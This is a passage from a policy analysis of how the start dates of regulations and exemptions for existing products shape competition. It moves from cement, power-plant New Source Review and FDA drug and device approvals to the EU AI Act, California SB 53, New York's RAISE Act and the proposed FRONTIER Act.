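The cement industry provides better evidence about competitors, because a typical regional market has about four plants. Ryan counted 15 entries into these markets between 1980 and 1990, but only four between 1990 and 1998. Prices rose after 1993 and existing plants were running close to capacity, which would normally attract new firms. Ryan estimated that the average sunk cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million.

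This increase is four to eight times the $5 million to $10 million that industry sources gave for certifying a new plant. Ryan inferred entry costs from how often companies entered, so anything else that discouraged newcomers after 1990, such as fear of further regulation, would look like a higher cost. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about $2 million to $85 million, so the true increase could be as small as the industry's figure.

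New Source Review had applied to cement since 1977 and did not change during the years Ryan studied, so it is not part of this estimate. The change in those years was the extra certification for new plants. The industry estimated that the operating permits existing plants needed cost about as much as this certification.

Ryan also simulated a rise in the cost of entry in two markets, one where nobody had built a cement plant yet and one where two companies were already selling cement. The difference between them is almost the same as the difference between an early law and a late one. The table compares each market at the lower and the higher cost of entry.

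| Effect of the higher cost of entry | No plants yet | Two existing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Years with four sellers, out of 200 | From 136 to 84 | From 132 to 78 |
| Average price per ton | From $66.66 to $68.12 | From $66.82 to $68.36 |
| Loss to buyers | $66 million | $63 million |
| Change in producers' profits | −$11 million | +$10 million |

Buyers lose about the same amount in both markets, but producers gain only if they are already in the market. In the empty market, every company pays the higher cost, and the profit from weaker competition does not make up for it. In the market with two existing companies, the larger one gains about $33 million, or 6 percent, which is more than its operating permit would have cost.

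The profit changes in both markets are within their margins of error, so the true effect could be zero. Ryan also assumed that demand for cement does not grow. In the entry model above, growth eventually makes room for newcomers even when a late law has raised their costs, so a fast-growing market might recover where Ryan's cannot. The simulation is still the clearest evidence that the same cost can hurt the first companies in a market if it comes early and help them if it comes late.

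### What happened to new factories

Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, studied plants that opened and closed between 1963 and 1992 in industries that cause smog. Since 1978 the government has decided each year which counties meet the federal air standards. In counties that don't, existing plants must install "reasonably available" controls, while new plants must match the lowest emissions anyone has achieved and buy offsets for what they still emit. Curtis (2018) says this division was still in place in 2004 and substantially raises the cost of entering polluting industries.

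In counties that failed the standards, 26 to 45 percent fewer plants opened. Some companies built in cleaner counties instead, so the number of new plants nationwide fell by less than that, if at all. But a company that wants to sell furniture or plastic parts near a particular city may have to build there, even if the county failed the standards.

Surprisingly, the rules in this case seem to have discouraged large companies from expanding more than they discouraged small newcomers. *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 1997), an earlier version of the study, compares new plants opened by large companies with several plants and by companies with only one. Inspectors visited the largest plants first, and openings fell first among the large companies. In metal containers, for example, these companies opened 106 plants between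 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992, while single-plant companies opened about 70 in each period.

In industrial chemicals, single-plant companies opened 176 plants between 1977 and 1982, up from 111 ten years earlier, but only 60 were still open in 1987. Becker and Henderson suggest that small companies were testing whether they could escape the rules, and that most found they could not compete. In the published version, they conclude that large plants built before the rules benefited from the exemption.

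A 1983 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported the opposite effect on size. It concluded that environmental regulation had reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in the industries with the biggest clean-up problems. Both results can be true, because the article covered heavily polluting industries in the 1970s, where the cost of equipment probably mattered more than how often inspectors came. For AI, this suggests that whether a rule protects large early movers depends partly on whom the regulator checks.

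### Studies that found a small effect or none

Several studies found much smaller effects. Levinson (1999), in *Grandfather regulations, new source bias, and state air toxics regulations*, found no significant difference in the age of commercial printing and paint manufacturing plants between states that exempted existing plants and states that did not. The 2022 draft of the boiler study cites this as evidence on New Source Review, but Levinson studied the states' own rules on toxic air pollution. Printing and paint plants may also be a poor test, since an exemption matters less when the rule costs little or the equipment wears out quickly.

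The evidence on power plants is also mixed. Stavins describes one study that found environmental regulation had raised the average age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. The study mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions, however. That may be because coal plants had stopped becoming more efficient in the 1970s, so newer plants were not necessarily cleaner. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found only suggestive evidence that New Source Review lengthened the lives of power plants, and only in the areas with the strictest rules. It found no discernible effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency.

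Bialek and colleagues found instead that the bias was smaller in states with strict sulfur rules and in counties that failed federal standards. The results may differ because "strict" can describe the rules for new plants or for old ones. An owner's decision depends on the gap between what an old plant and a new one must pay. Strict rules for new plants widen that gap, while strict rules for old plants narrow it. Counties that fail federal standards have tougher rules for both, so the bias there could grow or shrink. The finding about state rules is easier to interpret because new boilers already met New Source Review, so the state rules mostly added costs for old ones. This finding suggests that a government can reduce the harm of an exemption by gradually tightening the rules for whatever it exempted, without abolishing the exemption.

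### The case for exempting what already exists

New plants can usually meet a rule more cheaply than old ones, which is the best economic argument for an exemption. Stavins accepts this argument for the short term but objects that it ignores how owners react. In the example above, the exemption saves the $14 but keeps the old plant running twice as long as it would have with no rule.

Owners also relied on the earlier law, and if governments often changed the rules for finished projects, investors might demand higher returns or build less. But this argument supports an exemption only for as long as an owner could reasonably have expected the plant to run. Duke's owners could hardly claim in 1988 that they had built their plants expecting to replace the boilers several decades later without new controls. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that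 fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Newcomers also have a fairness claim, since they pay to comply with a rule that their competitors avoid.

The political argument may be the strongest. According to Cato Institute commentary on the Clean Air Act, an exemption limits opposition to a rule by spreading its cost over time and making it less visible. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants because such standards look like progress. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), the record of a panel discussion of Revesz and Lienke's book, traces the exemption to political compromises in Congress.

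If Congress would have passed nothing without the exemption, the fair comparison is with no law. By that standard, even a flawed rule could be worth having, since new plants were cleaner and old ones eventually closed. But nobody can check what Congress would have done, and supporters of any exemption can claim it was needed to pass the law. A government might also get the same political support with an exemption that expires.

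An exemption's effect also depends on whether the owner keeps it after closing the plant. When Congress created the market for sulfur dioxide permits in 1990, it gave existing plants free permits based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving the permits even after closing a plant. They could sell any they did not use, so running an old boiler still cost them the price of the permits it required. The free permits made existing companies richer but probably gave them no reason to keep an old plant open. Under New Source Review, by contrast, an owner lost the exemption by closing the plant.

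### What made the effect last

Power plants can run for 50 years or more if their owners keep repairing them, and the exemption had no end date. Congress relied on the old plants wearing out, but the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them running. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have made existing plants meet the standards for new ones within ten years, but it did not become law. By then the exemption was valuable to owners, who were prepared to defend it, and Hsu describes it as an invitation to seek favors from government. Unlike that exemption, the EU's delay for existing AI models has an end date.

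Congress required an exempt plant to get the same kind of permit as a new plant if it was modified, but this rule worked badly. Stavins explains that an owner who made an old plant more efficient would probably run it more, which could raise its expected emissions enough to trigger a review. Some owners therefore had reason to avoid improvements that would have saved fuel and reduced pollution overall. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found evidence that the risk of enforcement led plants to spend less on new equipment.

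The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) reports that routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count as a modification, but that the scope of this exception was in considerable dispute. In 1999 the government took action against several power companies, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as routine work. From 2002 the Bush administration allowed exempt plants to make more changes without a review, arguing that this would encourage modernization. Nash and Revesz agree that it encouraged some, but argue that it discouraged other improvements that owners would otherwise have made. Allowing owners to rebuild more without losing the exemption also gave them less reason to close their plants.

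## Start dates and exemptions for existing AI models

Congress exempted old boilers from New Source Review without an end date, and many owners kept them running for decades. AI laws also treat old and new differently, but usually for a much shorter time. One European exemption ended on December 2, 2026, another ends in August 2027, and a third has no end date for most of the systems it covers. American laws and bills mostly regulate old and new developers alike but give them different amounts of time to prepare.

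| Rule | What already existed | What comes later | When the difference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | On sale before August 2, 2025: comply by August 2, 2027 | Comply from release | August 2027, apart from lost training records |
| EU, high-risk systems in hiring, credit and similar uses | On sale before December 2, 2027: exempt unless the design changes significantly | Comply before first sale | Never, except for public authorities (August 2030) |
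| EU, high-risk systems built into regulated products | On sale before August 2, 2028: the same | Comply before first sale | The same |
| EU, marking of AI-generated content | On sale before August 2, 2026: comply by December 2, 2026 | Comply from release | December 2, 2026 |
| California, release reports | No report for models already on sale | Report before release | When the developer withdraws or substantially changes the old model |
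| FRONTIER Act (bill), safety framework and audit | Large developers at enactment: one year | 90 days after qualifying, or the rest of that year if longer | When the later developer has met its first deadline |

### What counts as the same model

The EU's delay covers Alder's existing general-purpose models but not its next one, and it can be hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. The developer's later changes do not make it a new model, even after it goes on sale, and the delay covers all of these stages.

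Suppose a developer, Alder, started selling a model in July 2025. In January 2026 it adds several months of reinforcement learning and sells the much better result under a new name. Under the Commission's interpretation, this is still the old model, so Alder has until August 2027 to comply. Birch, a competitor that released its first model in September 2025, has to comply immediately, even if its model is weaker than Alder's.

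The rule is stricter for anyone else who improves an old model. If Birch's changes exceed the one-third compute limit, it must meet the new rules for its version, while Alder could add the same amount of training and keep its delay. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) notes that earlier working documents also applied the limit to the original developer, but the final guidelines appear to have dropped this. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

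In the week after the cutoff, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 (August 5, 2025) and OpenAI released GPT-5 (August 7). Whether the EU treats them as new models depends on whether each company had done a new large pre-training run, which developers rarely disclose.

In practice, the delay has given Alder less than a two-year advantage, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026. For the first year, Birch faced no penalty for missing its obligations. Fines can now reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises "particular consideration" for companies that had not sold a model with systemic risk before August 2025. This should help Birch, but Birch can't rely on a promise about enforcement the way Alder can rely on a date in the law.

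Part of the exemption will outlast August 2027. Developers of old models will not have to retrain them, or reconstruct information about the training data if doing so is impossible or disproportionately expensive. They will have to disclose and justify the gap. This seems reasonable, since nobody can produce records that were never kept, but it means a developer with poor records benefits from having started early.

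### How long the exemption is worth having

Leading models don't stay on sale for long. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and stopped offering it to most developers in January 2026, after 22 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted about a year, until February 2026. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.5 through its developer platform for less than five months in 2025. New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November.

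A model that went on sale in July 2025 and lasted 22 months would be withdrawn in May 2027, three months before it had to comply. For many old models, the two-year delay is effectively a full exemption, though it covers only products that are about to be replaced. The Future Society estimates that complying costs about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations. Alder saves the whole amount if it retires the model before the deadline. If it keeps the model on sale and pays two years late, it saves about €140,000 at an interest rate of 8 percent.

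Unlike the power companies with their boilers, Alder also has little reason to keep an old model just to stay exempt. If selling an outdated model cost Alder $10 million a month in lost sales, avoiding a $1 million compliance bill would justify delaying its replacement by about three days. The Commission's broad definition of a model weakens this argument somewhat, because Alder can keep improving an old model without losing the exemption. But the improved model still has to comply in August 2027, and a developer that wants to stay ahead will probably need a new pre-training run before then.

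Once Alder has done that run, the exemption for its older models is worth even less. The Commission says that developers may write one copyright policy for all their models and reuse some risk measures. Alder therefore bears most of the fixed cost with its first new model, and after that the exemption saves it only the extra work on each old one.

The shortest exemption has already ended. Developers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems released on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until December 2. The European Commission had proposed giving older systems six months, and the European Parliament three. An entrant that launched in August had to pay for marking four months before its older competitors did, but this is unlikely to affect which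 companies are still in the market next year.

### Hiring, credit and medical systems

The exemption for high-risk systems could matter for much longer. Systems already on the market when the rules start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The EU defines high risk mainly by what a system is used for, regardless of model size. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the examples of software that analyzes CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The category also includes AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

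The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to December 2, 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Since the exemption covers whatever is on sale when the rules start, it now also covers every hiring system launched during the additional 16 months.

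The Omnibus also settled what "on sale" means. A company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose two companies, Cedar and Elm, make software that ranks job applicants. Cedar sells its first copy on November 30, 2027, and Elm sells its first on December 3. Cedar can still sell the same version to new customers in 2035 without a quality management system or the required technical documentation. Elm needs both before its first sale, at a cost of about €350,000 if the Commission's old estimates are right and Elm is starting from nothing. Cedar never pays this cost, so it is a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

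In this respect the exemption is more generous than New Source Review. A power company could keep its old boiler but had to meet the new standards if it built another of the same design, while Cedar can expand as much as it likes.

Elm's customers have new obligations too. An employer that buys Elm's software must, among other things, assign a trained person to oversee it, keep its logs and tell workers that it is in use. An employer that buys Cedar's is exempt from these duties because the exemption covers all "operators" of a system, which the AI Act defines to include employers that use it. Privacy and discrimination law still apply to both. When the GDPR took effect, websites dropped small vendors to reduce their own legal risk. Employers could avoid Elm for a similar reason, although a cautious employer might prefer a product that has passed the required checks.

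The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several benefits that now extend to companies with up to about 750 employees, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. If Elm is small, it may pay well under €350,000.

### A system that can't change

Cedar keeps the exemption only if it doesn't change the design. This will be difficult if its software depends on a language model rented from another company. If the developer retires that model after a year, Cedar has to connect its software to a different one, which may rank applicants quite differently.

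It's unclear whether this would count as a significant change. The AI Act's preamble equates the term with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the company did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. That assessment checks that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale, and an exempt system never had one. Power companies and the US government spent years in court over which repairs were routine, and this wording could lead to similar disputes.

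Simpler systems can stay the same for much longer. American lenders still use FICO 8, a credit score introduced in 2009. A hospital may use the same scanner for about ten years, and its manufacturer may sell the same design for much of that time. The exemption is likely to last longest for products like these, whose technology improves slowly, and to matter least for products built on the latest language models.

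The condition also gives companies a reason not to improve what they sell. If Cedar finds that its software ranks older applicants unfairly, a thorough fix might count as a significant change, and Cedar would then have to pay the full cost of compliance. A law meant to reduce discrimination could therefore discourage Cedar from correcting it. Owners of exempt power plants had the same reason to put off upgrades that would have made the plants cleaner.

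Cedar also saves less if it launches a new high-risk product. That product would require a quality management system, which covers the whole company, so the exemption would then save Cedar only the €20,000 to €30,000 of documentation for each old product. The exemption is worth most to companies that have stopped developing new products.

### The argument over the loophole

Before the EU agreed on the final text, Soares (2026) interviewed several critics of the exemption for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole". He warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems before the rules start, because those would face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the law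 indefinitely.

Although the incentive to launch early is bad for the public, it may help competition. The new dates became law in July 2026, which gave Elm more than 16 months to get a product on sale. In the entry model, firms that knew about an exemption in advance entered before the date, and the market ended up with as many firms as it would have had without a law. Only companies that start after December 2027 lose, including those whose founders have not yet thought of a product.

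The postponement may have helped small companies. Without technical standards, Elm would have had to work out for itself what the law required, probably with expensive lawyers. Cedar would have avoided the problem, since its product was already on sale. Starting the rules on time in August 2026 would have exempted fewer companies, but would have been hard on the rest.

### Different clocks in American law

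The FRONTIER Act's deadlines treat early and late developers differently, though it has no exemption as broad as the European one. Under the House bill, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor within one year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later.

If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, Alder would have until January 1, 2028 to comply. If Birch first qualified on July 1, 2027, it would have the same deadline and six months to prepare. But if it first qualified on March 1, 2028, it would have only until May 30. Birch could be fined up to $1 million for each day it was late, so being 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, more than 12 times the highest estimate of what a developer like Birch would spend on compliance in a year.

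Birch would have more than 90 days' warning. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, so a company that spends $400 million a year would take two and a half years to reach the $1 billion spending threshold. Birch could also read the frameworks that Alder and others had published, along with redacted copies of their audits. Alder would have to wait up to 180 days for the government to write the minimum requirements, so it might have only about six months of its year to work with the final rules.

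The deadlines for the top tier favor early companies even more. Developers in this tier must hire a licensed organization to assess them continuously. Those already in the tier have a year to do so, starting only when the government has licensed the first such organization with room for a client. A company that reaches the tier later has 90 days, whether or not any assessor still has room. If Alder and its peers have taken all the qualified assessors, the latecomer might be unable to comply. Any latecomer would be a large company, though, because the tier includes only companies with revenue above $5 billion over three years.

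California's SB 53 can give newcomers more time to comply than it gave the leading developers. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so developers already above the threshold had 94 days. The law's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in April 2027 would therefore not owe them until January 2028, about eight months later.

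New York gave existing developers longer notice, 280 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* reports that the law also bars large frontier developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement and fines them $1,000 a day if they don't file one. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a newcomer could complete it quickly.

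California and the FRONTIER Act have a small exemption for existing models. A developer must publish a report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already on sale when the requirement takes effect needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification by how the developer offers the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As in Europe, the exemption is short-lived because developers replace their models often. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework must still cover all of a large developer's frontier models, including old ones.

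### What it would cost to remove these advantages

The EU could narrow its high-risk exemption to cover only units sold before the start date. Cedar's existing customers could keep their software, but Cedar would have to comply before selling another copy. It would then pay the same €350,000 as Elm, losing the advantage that matters most to Elm. Some small suppliers would stop selling old products that earn too little to justify the cost. The rule would also be harder to apply to software than to machines, since a company could argue that a new user on an old subscription is not a new sale.

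An end date for exemptions would go further. The EU already requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, 32 months after the rules for hiring and credit start, and could apply the same deadline to systems for private users. Some useful products would disappear, and their users would have to pay for replacements that might not be better. Makers of medical devices would probably need longer than makers of hiring software. A five-year limit would give companies time to earn back most of what they had spent, and would still be far shorter than the life of an exempt boiler.

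End dates work only if companies expect them to hold. The EU has just postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due to start, so a company that had paid to be ready in August 2026 gained little over one that had done nothing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the rules to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates. A flexible date would have kept the rules from applying before companies could comply, but small companies would have had to plan without knowing when the rules would start. A fixed date with a published list of what officials must finish first might be a good compromise.

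The unequal deadlines in the FRONTIER Act would be cheap to fix. If Birch also got a year after qualifying, it could put off its middle-tier duties for about nine more months and save at most $1.8 million, less than half a percent of its yearly spending. The public would lose more, because a company that had just begun to build very powerful models could go a year without a published safety framework. Phasing in the duties would be safer. Developers would file release and incident reports from the first day, publish a framework after 90 days and undergo an audit after a year. Officials could also suspend the daily fines for a developer that shows it tried to hire an auditor and found none available. Phased duties are harder to explain and enforce than a single deadline, and the audit might come too late to find a serious problem in a newcomer's first large model.

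Congress could instead shorten the year Alder has to comply. A deadline of 90 days after the government publishes its final requirements would give both companies the same amount of time to meet the same rules. The leaders already publish system cards and safety frameworks, so they could probably meet that deadline. California gave them about as long in 2025.

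## Approval before sale: evidence from drugs and medical devices

Under most of the AI rules described so far, a company can start selling once it has met the requirements. Approval regulation also makes it wait for an authority to review and approve the product. American drug and device makers have worked under such rules for decades. Their records show that the order in which companies apply can matter, sometimes favoring the first applicant and sometimes later ones.

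### What approval adds to a fixed cost

Waiting for approval costs money because the company has already paid for development and can't yet earn anything from the drug. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 693 drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2007. The average review took 23.5 months. If a company spends $100 million on a drug and its investors expect a return of 11.5 percent a year, which is typical for biotechnology, a two-year wait adds about $24 million to what the drug has to earn.

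Waiting for approval can also use up patent protection, because a patent runs from the day of filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) points out that drug makers in the EU can recover some of this time and device makers can't. It describes a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development work aimed at Europe by about 13 percent.

Requiring approval also creates a risk of refusal. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) cites a government estimate that the FDA turns down 40 to 50 percent of new drug applications, although companies can resubmit with more data. If the $100 million drug has an even chance of approval, it must earn about $249 million if approved, instead of $124 million, to be worth developing. A large company with ten such drugs will almost certainly get some of them approved, while a startup with one drug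 has an even chance of ending up with nothing.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) presents a theory in which large companies can run experiments more cheaply than small ones. When the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to refuse good products from small companies and to approve bad ones from large companies. When it is long, the pattern reverses. A longer test could therefore help a small newcomer with a good product, provided it can afford the testing.

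Applicants may not know in advance how much evidence will be enough. Stern retells the story of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device for shrinking enlarged hearts and believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

The regulator also learns from each application, so later applicants deal with a better-informed authority than the first one did. Ordinary compliance costs don't change with the regulator's experience.

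### When drugs had to work as well as be safe

From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked. The immediate cause was thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe.

The 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective also applied to drugs already on sale. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products that it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Old drugs therefore did not get the open-ended exemption that old power plants did. But their makers could keep selling them during the review, which lasted more than a decade for some products, while the maker of a new drug earned nothing from it until the FDA approved it. Even if a late rule sets the same standard for everyone, early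 movers can keep selling while newcomers wait for approval.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year containing a new chemical compound between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more by going without useful new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones.

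*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) challenged Sam Peltzman's study in the journal that had published it. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive described policymakers' "exceedingly chilly reception" of such evaluations.

The dispute was mainly about what would have happened without the law. The number of new compounds rose slightly through the 1950s and then fell by more than half as soon as the law passed, which is hard to explain by chemists having already made the easy discoveries. But the thalidomide scandal broke at the same time and might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. A count of new drugs also can't show how many of the drugs that never appeared would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market.

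*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) listed five possible explanations for the decline in new drugs and compared the United States with Britain to separate them. British companies had access to the same science and had also lived through the thalidomide scandal, so a larger fall in America would suggest that American rules were a cause.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used British productivity trends in the same way to find which American companies the FDA's rules had hurt. Small companies, measured by their research spending, suffered what Thomas calls "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies saw only moderate declines and gained more in sales from the weaker competition than they lost from lower research productivity, which is the pattern *Raising Rivals' Costs* describes.

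Like the GDPR figures for small and large IT firms, the study sorts companies by size rather than by when they entered the market, so it can't show that the law protected early entrants. But no company could have become one of the largest overnight in 1962, so the companies that gained were nearly all early movers, even if they gained because of their size.

### Why a careful regulator may favor the first drug

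The economist George Stigler argued that we should infer the purpose of a regulation from who benefits. On that reasoning, if large, old companies do well, they have probably "captured" the regulator. But Carpenter shows with a mathematical model that such companies might do well under a neutral regulator too.

In the model, an agency updates its estimate of a drug's harm as trial results come in. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the agency's reputation, and recalling the drug later would not repair the damage, so the agency treats approval as irreversible. Waiting brings more evidence but angers patients who want the drug. The agency approves once the estimated harm is far enough below the benefit that more evidence isn't worth the delay.

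The order of entry affects the benefit side. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a drug that works for them stop pressing the agency for another. The agency therefore counts only the people whom a new drug would help and whom no existing drug helps. If L people have a disease and drug number i helps a share γᵢ of them, the benefit of approving drug number N is proportional to

L × γ_N × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γ_{N−1}).

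The table applies this formula to a disease with 100,000 patients.

| Application | Share of patients the drug helps | Patients it helps whom no earlier drug does |
|---|---|---|
| First drug | 50% | 50,000 |
| Second drug, equally good | 50% | 25,000 |
| Second drug, much better | 80% | 40,000 |
| Third drug, after two that help 50% each | 50% | 12,500 |

The much better second drug still counts for less than the first. Suppose the agency gives one point for every 1,000 newly helped patients and counts harm as 10 percent less important for each year it is delayed. A drug that does four points of harm every year does 40 points in total. If it were the first drug for the disease, it would bring 50 points of benefit, so the agency would eventually approve it. An equally good second drug with the same harm would bring only 25 points and would probably never be approved.

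The history of AIDS drugs fits the assumption about patients. Protesters crowded the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing an early AIDS drug, and the agency approved it quickly. Patients angry about the price of AZT, an earlier drug, instead chained themselves inside the New York Stock Exchange, and the maker cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. A second drug would have put downward pressure on the price, but patients apparently did not blame the agency for the lack of one.

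Companies that apply often also have an advantage in Carpenter's model. The agency has seen many of their products, so it is less uncertain about the next one and decides sooner. Up to a point, this is true even of a company with a below-average safety record. Studies of actual reviews in the 1990s found faster approval for companies with more applications, although the economist Mary Olson reported in 1999 that this advantage had since disappeared.

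The advantage for first drugs has limits. If the first drug helps 10 percent of patients and the second helps 90 percent, the agency will want to approve the second faster. The advantage also shrinks when companies submit new products quickly, because the agency expects another soon and has less reason to rush the first. Both limits could matter for AI, given how fast it has improved.

### How large the advantage is

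Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the theory on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. Later drugs for a disease waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in line, which can mean several places, added 3.6 months to the wait. The effect became stronger after the 1962 law. It depended heavily on the disease's characteristics and hardly at all on the company's, which supports the explanation based on patients and counts against capture.

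The gap between consecutive drugs is much smaller. Stern puts it at just over a week between the first and second drug in those results. In Stern's own data on 693 drugs, the wait grew by about 2 percent with each additional place in line. The first drugs in their groups took 19 months on average, so at that rate the tenth would take about four months longer.

A four-month gap is short compared with the years a drug can spend on the market, and part of it may have nothing to do with favoritism. The tenth drug for a condition often adds little to the first nine, so a regulator with limited staff has good reason to review something else first. The 2010 study also covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether later applicants were refused more often. The theory predicts that they would be, and a refusal is far worse for a newcomer than a few more months of waiting.

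### Why the first device waits longer

Stern ran the same test on 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, artificial heart valves and breast implants, and found the opposite. The first device in a category spent 34 percent longer in review, or 7.2 months, than the first device whose maker applied after the first was approved. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same numbers. Among later devices, order made no clear difference to review time.

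Bringing a high-risk device to market costs about $94 million on average, and Stern estimates that the delay adds at least $6.7 million, or about 7 percent. The delay also shortens the period when the device sells best. A first device typically has the market to itself for 3.8 years, or 2.8 years if it treats the heart. In a 2013 online discussion hosted by IGERT, a US program for doctoral students, Stern agreed that being first is still an advantage. However, approval shortens the first device maker's time alone on the market, whereas it lengthens the first drug maker's.

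Stern found that the first heart device in a new FDA category waited five to seven months longer for approval than later ones. The novelty of the technology, which might be expected to slow the FDA's review, explained almost none of the delay. Stern could separate the two effects because the FDA sometimes opens a new category for a product whose basic technology it already knows. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses, in the 1980s, and from 1997 it put some redesigned defibrillators in new categories.

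The FDA had no agreed way to test drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, when companies first applied to sell them in 2002. It published its criteria for judging them in 2008, after five applications. When it published such criteria for one kind of heart device, later reviews were about six months, or 41 percent, shorter.

This evidence is weaker because only 15 applications in the sample came after the FDA had published its criteria, and the agency may have written criteria first for the devices it already understood best. Stern tried to correct for the second problem by comparing each application with similar ones for devices that never got criteria. The comparison can't remove every difference, but a six-month effect is large enough that some of it is probably real.

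Small companies seem less likely to be first with a new kind of device. Stern found that small private companies with no large parent made up 7 to 17 percent of the firms that opened a new category of heart device and 14 to 23 percent of those that followed, depending on the definition. The samples are small, and the difference under one of the three definitions could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the cost of being first tends to fall on companies that can afford it.

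Competitors may want the first device to succeed. The FDA often asks panels of outside experts to vote on new devices. Stern studied 110 meetings on new drugs and devices and found that panel members with financial ties to industry were about 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device. The difference came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors, not to the applicant. One explanation is that the first approval makes the next one easier to get. Another is that people who take money from device makers are more optimistic about devices, and Stern's data can't rule that out.

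### How both results can be true

The agency in Carpenter's model learns about each drug and each company, but it learns nothing from one company's trials about how to judge the next company's product. That is a reasonable simplification for drugs, because nearly all go through the same three phases of human trials and the FDA has a long list of standard requirements. The first applicant for a disease therefore has little to work out. The main difference between the first drug and the fifth is how many patients are still waiting for a treatment.

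Devices vary much more than drugs. A heart valve and a breast implant need very different tests, surgeons may implant a new device in a way nobody has tried, and the FDA has regulated devices only since 1976. The first applicant and the agency have to work out together what counts as proof, and later applicants can copy the answer. Stern assumes that the FDA would prefer to approve early devices faster, as it does with drugs, but that the uncertainty outweighs this preference. The 7.2 months would then be the first device's extra wait from uncertainty, minus any time saved by patients' eagerness for treatment.

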